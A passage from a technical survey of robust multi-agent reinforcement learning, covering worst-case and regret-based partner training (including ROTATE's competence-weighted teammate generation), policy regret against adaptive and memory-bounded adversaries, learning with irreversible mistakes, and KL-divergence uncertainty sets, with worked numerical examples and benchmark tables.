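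In this experiment ε was 0.5, so the limit on how far the guarantee can fall is 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25. The guaranteed payoff is only 3, so a guarantee that could fall by as much as 11.25 is useless. The maximin policy's worst payoff still stayed at 3.00 because defecting earns at least 1 per round with any partner.

### Why payoff beat regret in the kitchen

The second experiment used a cooking game in which two players prepare tomato soup in a small kitchen, and both earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. Each player sees only the area nearby, and they can easily get in each other's way. Villin and colleagues prepared ten training partners and ten test partners, who differed in how much they valued the other player's reward and how strongly they avoided losses. They also tested the agents on scenarios from Melting Pot, a public benchmark. The scores are averages over two kitchen layouts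 and three training runs:

| Training method | Worst payoff, training | Largest regret, training | Worst payoff, new partners | Largest regret, new partners | Worst payoff, Melting Pot | Largest regret, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin payoff | 225.3 | 266.0 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Minimax regret | 144.3 | 230.7 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Equal probabilities | 96.8 | 357.6 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
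| Copies of itself only | 15.7 | 460.8 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 29.0 | 293.4 |

As expected from its objective, maximin training achieved a higher worst payoff with the training partners. Minimax regret training, as intended, had the smallest regret with both those partners and the researchers' own test partners. The two methods' worst payoffs were nearly the same with the test partners. More surprisingly, maximin also had a higher average payoff in all three sets and a much smaller regret on Melting Pot.

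Villin and colleagues suggest that their estimates of the best achievable payoff, which maximin training does not need, were too rough. They trained each best response for 10 million steps but the agent for up to 40 million, so the adversary may have underestimated the regret with some partners and given them too little weight.

Their other explanation is that worst-case training acted as a curriculum, giving the agent more practice with partners it was struggling with. The results for equal probabilities support this. That method directly maximises the average payoff over the training partners, yet it averaged 209.7, compared with 266.9 for maximin and 232.0 for minimax regret. It would not have scored lowest if all three methods had found their optimal policies. The results therefore reflect how quickly agents learn from each method as well as which goal is better, and more training could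 change the order.

The experiment also did not test the warning about hopeless partners. All the partners had learned to cook, and the worst payoff of 225.3 suggests that the agent could work reasonably well with each one. As a further precaution, the adversary had to choose a partner at random 5% of the time. Payoff was a good guide to where the agent needed practice because hopeless partners had already been removed.

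### Requiring competent teammates

A developer who wants a wider range of teammates can train a program to generate them, but must prevent it from generating hopeless ones. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025, since revised) requires each teammate to be competent, meaning that it earns at least K on average when it plays from the start with its best response. In the worked table, the best payoffs are 1.0 in L1, 0.6 in L2, 0.001 with N and 0 in D. Setting K at 0.5 removes N and D. Setting it at 0.7 also removes L2, which switches the worst-case rule's choice from B to A.

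Wang and colleagues also score agents by regret instead of payoff. They call an agent's regret with a teammate *cooperative regret*, and they aim to minimise the largest cooperative regret over all competent teammates.

In some games, no agent can reduce this largest regret to 0. Suppose two players each pick up one of two objects at the same time, and succeed only if they pick different ones. A teammate that always takes the first object is competent, and so is one that always takes the second. An agent that doesn't know which of these teammates it has can do no better in the worst case than choose at random and fail half the time.

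ROTATE alternates between two phases. In one, it holds the agent's policy fixed and trains a new teammate, along with a best response to that teammate, to make the agent's regret large. In the other, it trains the agent with teammates drawn with equal probability from all those generated so far. ROTATE resembles PAIRED, with a teammate generator in place of the maze designer, but PAIRED does not store earlier environments.

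Maximising regret alone can favour teammates with whom the team earns little. In Wang and colleagues' example, the agent chooses A or B (not the policies in the worked table) and the teammate chooses X or Y. If the teammate plays X, the team earns 5 whatever the agent does. If the teammate plays Y, the team earns 1 when the agent plays A and 0 when it plays B. The agent's regret is always 0 with X and is positive with Y unless the agent always plays A, so a teammate that maximises regret plays Y. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the agent can learn only from Y, where its choice affects the payoff. But Y is a much worse teammate than the agent should expect to meet.

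To enforce competence, Wang and colleagues reward the teammate for how well it does with its best response. Let S be the teammate's payoff with its best response and X its payoff with the agent. The teammate maximises

(S − X) + λS

where λ is the weight on competence. A proof shows how large λ has to be. Let R_max be the highest payoff that any teammate earns with its best response, and R_min the lowest payoff that any teammate earns with the agent. The teammate with S = R_max scores at least λR_max, because regret is never negative. The teammate that maximises the reward must score at least as much:

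(1 + λ)S − X ≥ λR_max

X is at least R_min, so

S ≥ (λR_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

The right-hand side is at least K whenever

λ ≥ (K − R_min) / (R_max − K)

With a best return of 10, a lowest return of 0 and K = 8, this gives λ ≥ 8/2 = 4. A lower weight can fail. Suppose the agent already cooperates perfectly with the best teammate, so that S and X are both 10. At λ = 4, that teammate scores 0 + 40 = 40, while an incompetent teammate that earns 7.6 with its best response and 0 with the agent scores 7.6 + 30.4 = 38. At λ = 3, the scores are 30 and 30.4, so the incompetent teammate wins.

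The required weight grows quickly as K approaches the maximum, from 9 at K = 9 to 99 at K = 9.9. At that point the teammate is rewarded almost entirely for competence and gains little by exposing the agent's weaknesses.

### Competent at the start, hopeless later

This guarantee covers only games that the teammate plays with its best response from the start. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a kitchen with a narrow corridor. The robot cooks well, but if a partner comes too close, it performs a safety stop and blocks the corridor for the rest of the game. A best-response partner keeps its distance, so the stop never happens and the robot counts as competent. If an agent does come too close, nobody could finish a dish after that, so a single mistake in effect turns the rest of the game into D.

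The competence reward doesn't discourage this. Suppose the robot earns S = 10 with its best response and X = 0 with the agent, because the agent triggers the stop immediately. At λ = 4, the robot scores 10 for regret and 40 for competence, a total of 50. No teammate can score higher, since S can't exceed 10 and X can't fall below 0. Increasing λ doesn't help, because the stop never affects S.

Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the training objective, not of the teammate's behaviour. An objective encourages sabotage if a teammate can raise its score by becoming incompetent in situations it reaches with the agent. For example, a robot teammate might stop because a developer programmed it to do so for safety, or because it learned to stop as a way to increase the agent's regret. Training rewarded the robot for ruining the game only in the second case, although its behaviour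 is the same in both.

By this definition, a teammate is not necessarily a saboteur just because the agent scores badly with it. The teammate may follow a convention the agent has not learned, such as passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it. Such a teammate is useful for training, as long as some other partner could have done well with it from the same position.

ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from positions throughout the game. Let V be the highest payoff that any partner could earn with the teammate from a given position onwards. The teammate's score is the sum of four averages:

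- the agent's regret from positions that the teammate reaches with the agent
- the agent's regret from positions that the teammate reaches with its best response
- λ₁ times V, for positions reached with the agent
- λ₂ times V, for positions reached with the best response

To estimate these averages, the program can save a position from one pairing and restart the game there with the other partner. If the game doesn't allow this, the program can switch partners partway through.

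After the robot stops, V is 0 and so is the agent's regret, because no partner could do better, so those positions add nothing to the robot's score. If the robot keeps working in a way the agent doesn't understand, the same positions can add both regret and a competence reward.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound for this objective. Here R_max is the highest average of V that any teammate could achieve, weighting positions by λ₁ and λ₂, and R_min is the lowest average payoff from visited positions that any teammate could give the agent. With Λ = λ₁ + λ₂, a teammate that maximises the objective satisfies

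average V ≥ (ΛR_max + 2R_min) / (Λ + 2)

If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 4, R_max is 10 and R_min is 0, the average must be at least 8. In this case, positions reached with the agent and those reached with the best response count equally.

Some positions can still be hopeless even when the average meets the bound. Suppose no position is worth more than 10, and the positions reached with the best response are all worth 10. Those reached with the agent then need to average only 6, so 40% of them could be worth nothing. The bound also no longer guarantees a payoff of K from the start. Sabotage now has a downside for the teammate, but the bound still allows it.

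A small game tests whether the new objective helps. Two players choose among three actions, H, T and S, for up to five rounds. H and T allow them to cooperate in two different ways. If either player chooses S, the team loses 1 and the game ends. Teammates that maximised regret from the start of the game chose S with a probability close to 1 in more than a third of the 341 positions in which a player must act. ROTATE's teammates almost never chose S in any of them.

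Wang and colleagues also varied the competence weights. When they measured regret only from the start, the average probability of sabotage was still 0.21 at λ = 5, the highest weight they tried. When they measured regret throughout the game, the probability fell to 0 at λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 0, but was 0.08 at λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 5. This fits the theory, since λ₁ rewards competence in the positions where sabotage would hurt the agent.

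### Requiring a teammate to have a reason

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) restricts the adversary differently, by requiring its policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. In the paper's opening example, the agent chooses between two actions, and the adversary has an action E that makes the team lose 1 whatever the agent does. An unrestricted adversary always plays E. The restriction rules out E, which is never a best response because the adversary's other actions always earn more. The agent then does best by playing its two actions equally often, which earns at least 0.5 on average with any remaining adversary.

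The two requirements exclude different teammates. The robot chef may be a best response to the partner who stays out of its way, which would satisfy Lauffer and colleagues' rule even though the robot blocks the kitchen for everyone else. A teammate that does reasonably well from every position may satisfy a competence requirement but fail Lauffer and colleagues' rule, because it isn't the best response to any partner.

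Lauffer and colleagues' rule also has a loophole, because the partner that justifies a teammate's behaviour may itself make reward impossible. In one of their games, two players collect coloured coins and earn a reward when they meet and show coins of the same colour. With a partner who never collects a coin, every policy earns 0, so every policy is a best response, including never collecting a coin, and the rule, read literally, excludes nothing in this game.

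The training method probably avoids the loophole in practice. It trains the adversary to do well with a helper program, which learns to steer the adversary towards habits that hurt the agent. A helper that never collected coins couldn't do this, because it would give the adversary no reason to change its behaviour. Still, Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that training converges to policies satisfying the rule.

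In a version of the coin game where players cannot see each other, an unrestricted adversary held every agent to a score of 0 by collecting no coins. An agent trained against such an adversary also ended training at 0, while one trained against a restricted adversary reached 0.65 and later scored 0.72 and 0.88 against two kinds of restricted attack.

Restricted adversaries can also expose real weaknesses. In a cooking game, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with an adversary that moved around the kitchen anticlockwise. The agent had learned to expect clockwise traffic, so the two kept blocking each other. Unlike a saboteur, this adversary exposes a weakness the agent can correct.

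### Six cooperative tasks

Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods on Level-Based Foraging, in which two players collect apples on a grid, and on five kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. One of the other methods, Minimax Return, generates teammates who minimise the agent's payoff. The researchers tested each agent with 9 to 13 unfamiliar but competent teammates per task, some of them trained and others written by hand. The scores are the percentage of apples collected for foraging and points for the kitchens, at 20 points per soup:

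| Task | ROTATE | Minimax Return | PAIRED | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 19.0 | 63.8 | 85.8 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 85.8 | 145.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 186.2 | 181.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 75.3 | 72.1 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 101.6 | 111.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 50.5 | 103.5 |

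ROTATE came first on five tasks, but only narrowly on some. Minimax Return came first on Asymmetric Advantages and last on Level-Based Foraging and Forced Coordination.

The layouts explain this pattern. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a separate half of the kitchen with everything needed to make soup. The best teams divide the work, but an agent can do well alone, and no teammate can reduce its score to 0. In Level-Based Foraging, both players must be present to collect an apple, and in Forced Coordination neither can deliver a soup without the other. A teammate can therefore create D in these two tasks by doing nothing.

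Minimax Return also had the lowest worst-case score of all the methods on those two tasks. With its least compatible teammate, its agent achieved 15% of the estimated best payoff in foraging and 16% in Forced Coordination, compared with 79% and 47% for ROTATE. Training for the worst case led to these low scores because the worst teammates in training were unlike any that the agent met in the tests.

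In Villin and colleagues' kitchen environment, by contrast, an adversary that minimised payoff worked better than one that maximised regret. Their adversary chose among partners who had already learned to cook, while Minimax Return trains its own teammates and can make them as unhelpful as the layout allows. The two results are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the adversary can produce a partner so unhelpful that the agent cannot succeed.

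The benchmarks give weaker support for measuring competence throughout the game. When Wang and colleagues kept ROTATE's weights but measured regret and competence only from the start, the agent did better on most tasks than with no competence reward, and on four of the six it came closer to full ROTATE. They conclude that the simpler bound is enough to reduce sabotage in these tasks. The clearest evidence for the more complicated objective is still the small game with the S action, which they designed to make sabotage easy.

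Higher weights generally made teammates easier to work with during training. On Level-Based Foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, they also improved results with unfamiliar teammates. But on the other three tasks, intermediate weights worked best, presumably because very cooperative teammates hide the agent's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues searched for good weights on each task rather than calculating them from a chosen K, and settled on values from 2 and 4 in Counter Circuit to 10 and 10 in Coordination Ring.

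ROTATE also depends on estimates of the best achievable payoff. To check them, the researchers trained new best responses to five teammates on each of two tasks, for twice as long as the originals. The average difference was small, but in Counter Circuit individual estimates ranged from 23 points below the new best response's payoff to 29 points above it. In Asymmetric Advantages, estimated regret stayed negative after the eighth round of training, so the supposed best responses did worse than the agent.

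A further test used imitations of human players, which the researchers trained on recordings of people playing Overcooked. ROTATE's score ranged from 61% to 87% of what two copies of the imitation earned together. Minimax Return again did slightly better than ROTATE on Asymmetric Advantages (73% to 70%) and much worse on Forced Coordination (25% to 61%).

Even with the competence reward, 2 of the 30 teammates that ROTATE generated for Level-Based Foraging stood idle and earned 0 with everyone. They did little harm, because the agent drew its training partners from the whole collection with equal probability. An adversary choosing partners from the same collection to minimize the agent's payoff would have chosen only those two.

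## Environments with long and short memories

Some environments, like the robot chef that stops for good, react to the agent once and ignore it from then on. They aren't payoff-constant, because the agent's early choices greatly affect its payoff, but anything the agent learns from a wrong choice comes too late to use.

### A first action that decides every later loss

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, build the simplest case. A learner picks one of k actions in each of T rounds and then sees the loss from that action, a number between 0 and 1. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm, so it can find an action y that the learner takes in round 1 with some probability p above 0. It then sets these losses:

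- In round 1, every action costs 0.
- In all later rounds, every action costs 1 if the learner began with y, and 0 if it began with anything else.

The learner's expected total loss is p(T − 1), while repeating any action other than y would have incurred no loss. Some action must have a probability of at least 1/k, so with two actions and 1,000 rounds, the adversary can cause an expected loss of at least 499.5 for any algorithm.

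The usual score in this field, *ordinary regret*, does not register the damage. It takes the learner's actual past as given and asks how much the learner would have saved by taking some action z in each round instead:

E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over z of E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, z)]

Here X_t is the learner's action in round t, and f_t gives the loss after each sequence of actions. A learner that began with y incurs a loss of 1 in each of rounds 2 and 3, whatever action it takes. Changing its actions in those rounds would not have reduced its loss, so its ordinary regret is 0.

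*Policy regret* asks what would have happened if the learner had taken z from the start and the adversary had reacted to that:

E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over z of Σ f_t(z, …, z)

This is regret as defined for a fixed environment, with the alternatives limited to repeating one action. In the example, it equals p(T − 1) if any action other than y is available, so it grows linearly with the number of rounds.

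The two scores can also rank strategies in opposite orders. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (4 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one player defects) against a tit-for-tat opponent, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 400 and one that always defects earns 104. Yet the cooperator has an ordinary regret of 100, because defecting against each of the opponent's actual moves would have earned 5 instead of 4. The defector has an ordinary regret of 0 and a policy regret of 296.

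Arora and colleagues point out that a learner could exploit this. If some action always causes the adversary to assign a loss of 1 to every action in the next round, repeating that action keeps ordinary regret low because the alternatives look equally bad.

Policy regret measures the right thing, but minimising its largest value over all adversaries is close to useless. Suppose the loss is 0 in every round if the learner's first action is the safe one, and 1 in every round otherwise. For any algorithm, the adversary can make the safe action one that the learner plays first with probability at most 1/k, so the policy regret is at least T(1 − 1/k). A learner that picks an action at random and repeats it forever never has a larger policy regret than that, against any adversary. So no algorithm has a better guarantee than this learner, which ignores all its evidence.

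### Opponents that forget

Arora and colleagues address this by limiting the adversary's memory. An adversary is *m-memory-bounded* if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious adversary has m = 0, and one that penalizes the learner for switching actions has m = 1. The adversary can still change the losses over time in any way.

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B in each of 1,000 rounds, with a partner who normally produces L1, where A earns 1.0 and B earns 0.5. Choosing B offends the partner, and while the partner is offended both choices earn 0, as in D. If the partner never forgives, an agent that tries B once, in round 1, earns 999.5 less than it would by always choosing A. If the partner forgives after five rounds, the agent earns only 5.5 less, so an agent that doesn't know which choice gives offence can find out with little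 loss.

The learner still needs a way to tell the effect of its current action from the after-effects of earlier ones. Arora and colleagues do this by converting an ordinary learning algorithm:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, get an action from the algorithm and repeat it for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss, as if the block had been a single round.

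During the first m rounds of a block, the losses may still depend on the previous block. After that, the adversary remembers only the repeated action, so the loss is exactly what it would have been if the learner had never done anything else. The ordinary and policy comparisons therefore differ by at most m per block. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), even against adversaries that react, then:

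policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The last term covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer blocks shrink the middle term, which comes from the adversary's memory, but they increase the first, because the algorithm gets fewer chances to learn.

For EXP3, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards actions with low estimated losses, R(J) is √(7Jk log k). Choosing τ = (T / (7k log k))^(1/3) makes the policy regret at most about

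(m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

With two actions and m = 5, this gives:

| Rounds | Block length | Bound on policy regret | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | none, since blocks must be longer than m | none |
| 1 million | 47 | about 128,000 | 0.128 |
| 1 billion | 469 | about 12.8 million | 0.013 |

The regret per round goes to 0, but slowly. The learner can choose these block lengths without knowing m, though knowing it helps. For example, with m = 5 and a million rounds, blocks of about 218 rounds would reduce the regret bound to about 69,000.

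Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method existed. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, showed that T^(2/3) is the best possible growth rate, apart from logarithmic factors, even for m = 1 and even if the learner sees the loss of every action after each round. Their adversary bases each loss on the learner's previous action and adds a penalty for switching, so seeing the current losses of all the actions doesn't reveal what the loss would have been after a different previous action. The result concerns only the growth rate, and the lower bound itself, T^(2/3) / (500 log₂ T), is about 1 after a million rounds.

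### Opponents whose memory is longer than it looks

The bound assumes that old actions stop mattering after m rounds, and that the learner has time for many blocks of more than m rounds each. A rival who keeps a running count of all the agent's actions violates the first assumption. So does an adversary that Arora and colleagues design against EXP3. It uses the whole history to compute the probability with which EXP3 is about to choose each action, and sets that action's loss equal to that probability. EXP3 then chooses nearly uniformly and, with two actions, loses about half a point per round, although repeating either action would have lost very little per round in the long run.

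Opponents with short memories can violate the condition too. Suppose an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects whenever either player defected in the previous round. It remembers only one round, but after a single defection by the agent it defects forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that players can store information about the distant past in their recent actions. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, satisfies the condition with m = 1 because it depends only on the agent's last move.

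Liu and colleagues instead require the opponent's memory to fade. If two histories share the same last L rounds, the probability of any action after one history must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5 and ten shared rounds, the probabilities can differ by only about 0.05%. This excludes both the unforgiving opponent and exact tit-for-tat, because no action may have a positive probability after one history and zero after another. One of their algorithms needs γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. No history could then change the probability of any action by more than a factor of 8/7, so the opponent would hardly react at all.

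*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the adversary remember everything but caps the total size of its reactions at the order of √T. The first-action adversary exceeds this cap, because one action changes the loss by 1 in every later round. An adversary that adds loss whenever the agent switches actions may also exceed it, even though it remembers only one action, so the cap is neither stricter nor looser than a memory bound.

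Policy regret can grow more slowly than T^(2/3) if the opponent's way of reacting never changes. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies opponents that respond to the learner's last m policies by a fixed rule, where small changes in policy produce only small changes in the response. The learner keeps one policy for many games and discards the first m − 1 of them, while the opponent adjusts. The learner switches early if the results rule out the model that made the policy look good. Policy regret then grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million games, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, before constants. Feng and Loh's lower bound doesn't apply because their adversary changes its losses over time. Arora's games also start afresh each time, so a mistake in one game can't leave the environment in a worse state for the next.

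### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

Bounding the adversary's memory amounts to assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Arora and colleagues compare the bound to an earlier theorem by Ryabko and Hutter, in which an agent can eventually learn to do well in environments that allow rapid recovery. Many real environments don't allow it; for example, a robot that drives off a cliff can't try again in the next block of rounds.

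In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour, which is a bad idea if some kinds are fatal. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. It may ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach 0 as the number of rounds grows.

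The standard for success has to be stricter here. Suppose the mentor never takes a risk, while the agent runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds. Its shortfalls add up to only 1, which would be excellent in an ordinary problem of that length. Yet its chance of surviving all 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore aims for total regret that shrinks to 0 as the number of rounds grows.

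A memory bound removes traps from the environment class. Another option is to keep the traps and give the agent a mentor, who provides information that the agent could not safely collect alone. In the first-action example, one question is enough if the mentor knows which action to avoid. Using a mentor is often more realistic, since an environment may contain traps even when the analysis assumes it has none, but it requires someone who already knows where the traps are.

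### Losses that depend on recent use

Policy regret as defined above compares the learner only with repeating a single action, which can be a very low standard. Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, give an example with two actions. Playing an action incurs a loss of 0 if the learner used it once in the last two rounds, counting the current one, and 1 if the learner used it in both. Repeating either action for T rounds gives a total loss of T − 1 and a policy regret of 0, even though alternating between the two would give a total loss of 0.

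Malik and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best sequence of actions, and a memory bound is then no longer enough. If the losses can change arbitrarily over time, the adversary can toss a coin in each round to decide which of two actions has loss 1, and no learner can match the sequence that picks the other action every time. A fixed rule for losses can still work like a combination lock. Suppose every action has loss 1, except that one particular action has loss 0 when it follows a secret sequence of m − 1 actions (m includes the current action). With two actions and m = 20, there are 524,288 possible sequences, and the learner sees only losses of 1 until it plays the right one followed by that particular action.

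A further restriction makes an action's loss depend only on how many times the learner used it in the last m rounds. This suits a worker who tires of a repeated task, or a viewer who grows bored with a genre. With ten actions and m = 5, the learner has 50 average losses to estimate instead of one for each of 100,000 recent histories. With K actions over T rounds, there is an algorithm whose regret is at most of order mK√T, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than order √(mKT). If m grows in proportion to T, the worst-case regret also grows in proportion to T.

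The upper bound is mainly of theoretical interest. Its constant is 1,200, so with two actions, m = 5 and 95% confidence, it drops below the largest possible loss only after about 38 billion rounds. The algorithm also begins with a list of K^√T candidate plans, which no computer could store for a long problem.

### How much memory is worth to an adversary

These results concern how fast a learner's regret grows. Memory can also change the worst-case payoff of an agent that fully knows the rules of the game. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) study an adversary that can misreport the world's state to the agent, within limits, but can't change the world itself.

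In a small example from Kaplowitz and colleagues, the agent first chooses between two moves, called left and right here. Left leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and right leads to state 1 or state 2. The adversary sees the state and reports either the true state or one particular neighbour. The agent then picks a final action, whose payoff depends on the true state. Kaplowitz and colleagues calculate that the agent's value is 0.25 when neither side has any memory and 0 when both remember the first move.

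The agent's own memory can't hurt it, since it could ignore what it remembers. The adversary benefits from memory because the most damaging reporting rule differs between the two branches. It should always report state 2 as state 3 after left, and report state 2 truthfully two thirds of the time after right. Without memory, it has to use one rule for both branches, and the best compromise leaves the agent with 0.25. With memory, it can ensure that the agent does no better on either branch than if it ignored the reports, and going left is then worth the same as going right.

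In a version of the Atari game Freeway, the value rose instead, from about 0.759 without memory to 0.817 with it, compared with 0.857 when there was no adversary. Both sides again gained memory, and the agent used its own to detect false reports. Limiting the adversary's memory alone can therefore only help the agent. Much earlier work limited both sides' memories for convenience, which can make the worst case look better or worse than it is.

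### An opponent that repairs its weaknesses

Some opponents remember a weakness because the agent exploited it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) describes a game with eight stones in which players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent opens by taking two. The player can then take one or two, but either choice wins only if the opponent errs at the resulting position. The opponent becomes less likely to err at a position each time the game reaches it.

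Suppose the player's first choice wins 90% of the time at the start, and each use multiplies that chance by 0.99. After 41 practice games, the player will have won about 74% of them on average, but the chance of winning the next one is just under 60% because the opponent has changed.

In Lyu and Xu's model, the player practises for as long as it likes and then either selects one strategy for the next game or abstains. It wants a strategy whose chance of winning is at least a target q. Policy regret doesn't help with this choice, because it measures performance in the games already played. If only one strategy is available, regret is always 0, but the player still has to decide whether to use that strategy in the next game.

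A player that always abstains never selects a bad strategy, so a safety requirement alone is trivial to meet. Lyu and Xu therefore impose two requirements, each over a different class of environments. First, the player must select a strategy below the target q with probability at most ε in every environment where repairs last, meaning that a strategy that has fallen below q does not rise above it while the player keeps using it. Second, the player must select a good strategy with probability at least 1 − ε, but only in environments where some strategy starts at least Δ above q and no strategy's chance of winning falls by more than λ per game. No method could meet the second requirement over the wider first class, because that class includes opponents against whom no strategy is ever good enough.

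The player also has to hide when it will stop. If its stopping time depends only on the results, an opponent that sees the same results can repair the weakness just before the game that counts. Tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to abstain does not solve this. Lyu and Xu's method draws a secret threshold between 0 and 1 at the start and selects the strategy once a running measure of the evidence reaches that threshold. The measure rises by at most ε per game, so the opponent can't identify a moment when a repair is likely to work.

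Secrecy requires many practice games. Their number has to grow in proportion to q(1 − q)/(εΔ²), and the strategy's advantage has to last about that long. For a target of 0.6, a strategy that starts at 0.65 and ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees success within 102,400 games if the chance of winning falls by no more than about 0.0000002 per game. The constants are probably far too conservative, since the matching lower limit is only 120 games. In a simulation where the strategy weakened after its 100th win and again after its 100,000th, the method selected correctly in 97% of runs, compared with 53% for a standard likelihood-ratio test.

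More practice against an opponent that learns quickly can lead to a worse choice of strategy. Lyu and Xu replayed recorded rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a bot that counts how often its opponent repeats a move or switches in either direction. The player had three strategies, one for each of these habits, and a target of 0.55. The method selected a strategy that still met the target in 8.8% of replays when 80 further rounds were available, but in only 1.6% when 200 were. With 200 rounds, its first test of a strategy lasted 32 rounds instead of 2, so the bot had learned the pattern by the end of the test.

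## Limiting departures from a reference model

Memory bounds restrict how an environment may behave. Another group of remedies instead restricts how much weight the adversary can put on each environment. The analyst chooses a *reference model*, the distribution over environments that seems most plausible, and either limits how far the adversary can depart from it or penalizes departures. D can stay in the class because the reference model gives it a low probability.

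Suppose the reference model P gives L1 and L2 a probability of 0.495 each and D a probability of 0.01. On average A earns 0.594 and B earns 0.545, so an analyst who trusted P completely would choose A. The adversary replaces P with another distribution Q. The usual measure of how far Q has moved is *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(μ) ln[Q(μ) / P(μ)]

The sum is over environments. It is 0 if Q equals P, and infinite if Q gives any probability to an environment that has probability 0 under P. Doubling D's probability to 0.02 gives a KL divergence of about 0.004, while moving all the probability to D gives ln 100, or about 4.61.

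### A hard limit

The simplest restriction lets the adversary choose any Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ r. These distributions form an *uncertainty set* of radius r, and a policy's guarantee is its lowest expected payoff over the set:

| Radius r | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.594 | 0.545 |
| 0.01 | 0.537 | 0.533 |
| 0.1 | 0.417 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.348 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.124 |
| 4.61 or more | 0 | 0 |

B overtakes A at a radius of about 0.012. At a radius of ln 100, or about 4.6, the adversary can put all its weight on D, and every policy, including C, ties at 0. More generally, if D has probability ε in the reference model, all policies tie once r reaches ln(1/ε). Because of the logarithm, reducing ε to one in a million raises this threshold only to 13.8.

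That is less worrying than it sounds because these radii are very large. A radius of 0.69 already lets the adversary turn a fair coin into one that always lands heads. An analyst who chose a radius of 4.61 would have little trust in the reference model.

However, D can affect the choice of policy at much smaller radii, even though A and B earn the same in D. At r = 0.011, the rule chooses A, by 0.534 to 0.532. Without D, and with L1 and L2 equally likely, the rule chooses B at the same radius, by 0.543 to 0.541. Including D lowers B's payoff more than A's because B earns almost the same in L1 and L2, so the adversary has no other good way to lower B's payoff.

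If the adversary can replace a fraction δ of the reference model with anything it likes, it always replaces the full fraction with D, the worst environment for every policy. Each policy's guarantee is then 1 − δ times its average payoff, so a rule meant to be cautious just maximises average payoff and picks A for every δ below 1. Without D, an adversary with δ = 0.2 would use L2 against A and L1 against B, and the rule would pick B, which guarantees 0.54 compared with 0.52 for A.

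### A price instead of a limit

The analyst can also charge the adversary for departures instead of forbidding them. The adversary may now choose any Q but pays KL(Q‖P)/b, so a policy's score is:

V(π) = min over Q of [Σ Q(μ)U(π, μ) + KL(Q‖P)/b]

Departures are expensive when b is small and cheap when it is large. At the adversary's best reply, shifting a little probability from one environment to another must not lower the total. This requires U(π, μ) + (1/b) ln[Q(μ)/P(μ)] to be the same for every environment, which gives:

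Q(μ) = P(μ) exp(−bU(π, μ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of P(μ) exp(−bU(π, μ)) over all environments, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The adversary multiplies each environment's probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the agent's payoff rises. With this Q, the relative entropy is −b Σ Q(μ)U(π, μ) − ln Z. Dividing by b and adding the expected payoff cancels the payoff terms and leaves:

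V(π) = −(1/b) ln Z = −(1/b) ln E[exp(−bU(π, μ))]

where the expectation uses the reference model. In the worked table this is:

V(π) = −(1/b) ln[0.495 exp(−bU(π, L1)) + 0.495 exp(−bU(π, L2)) + 0.01]

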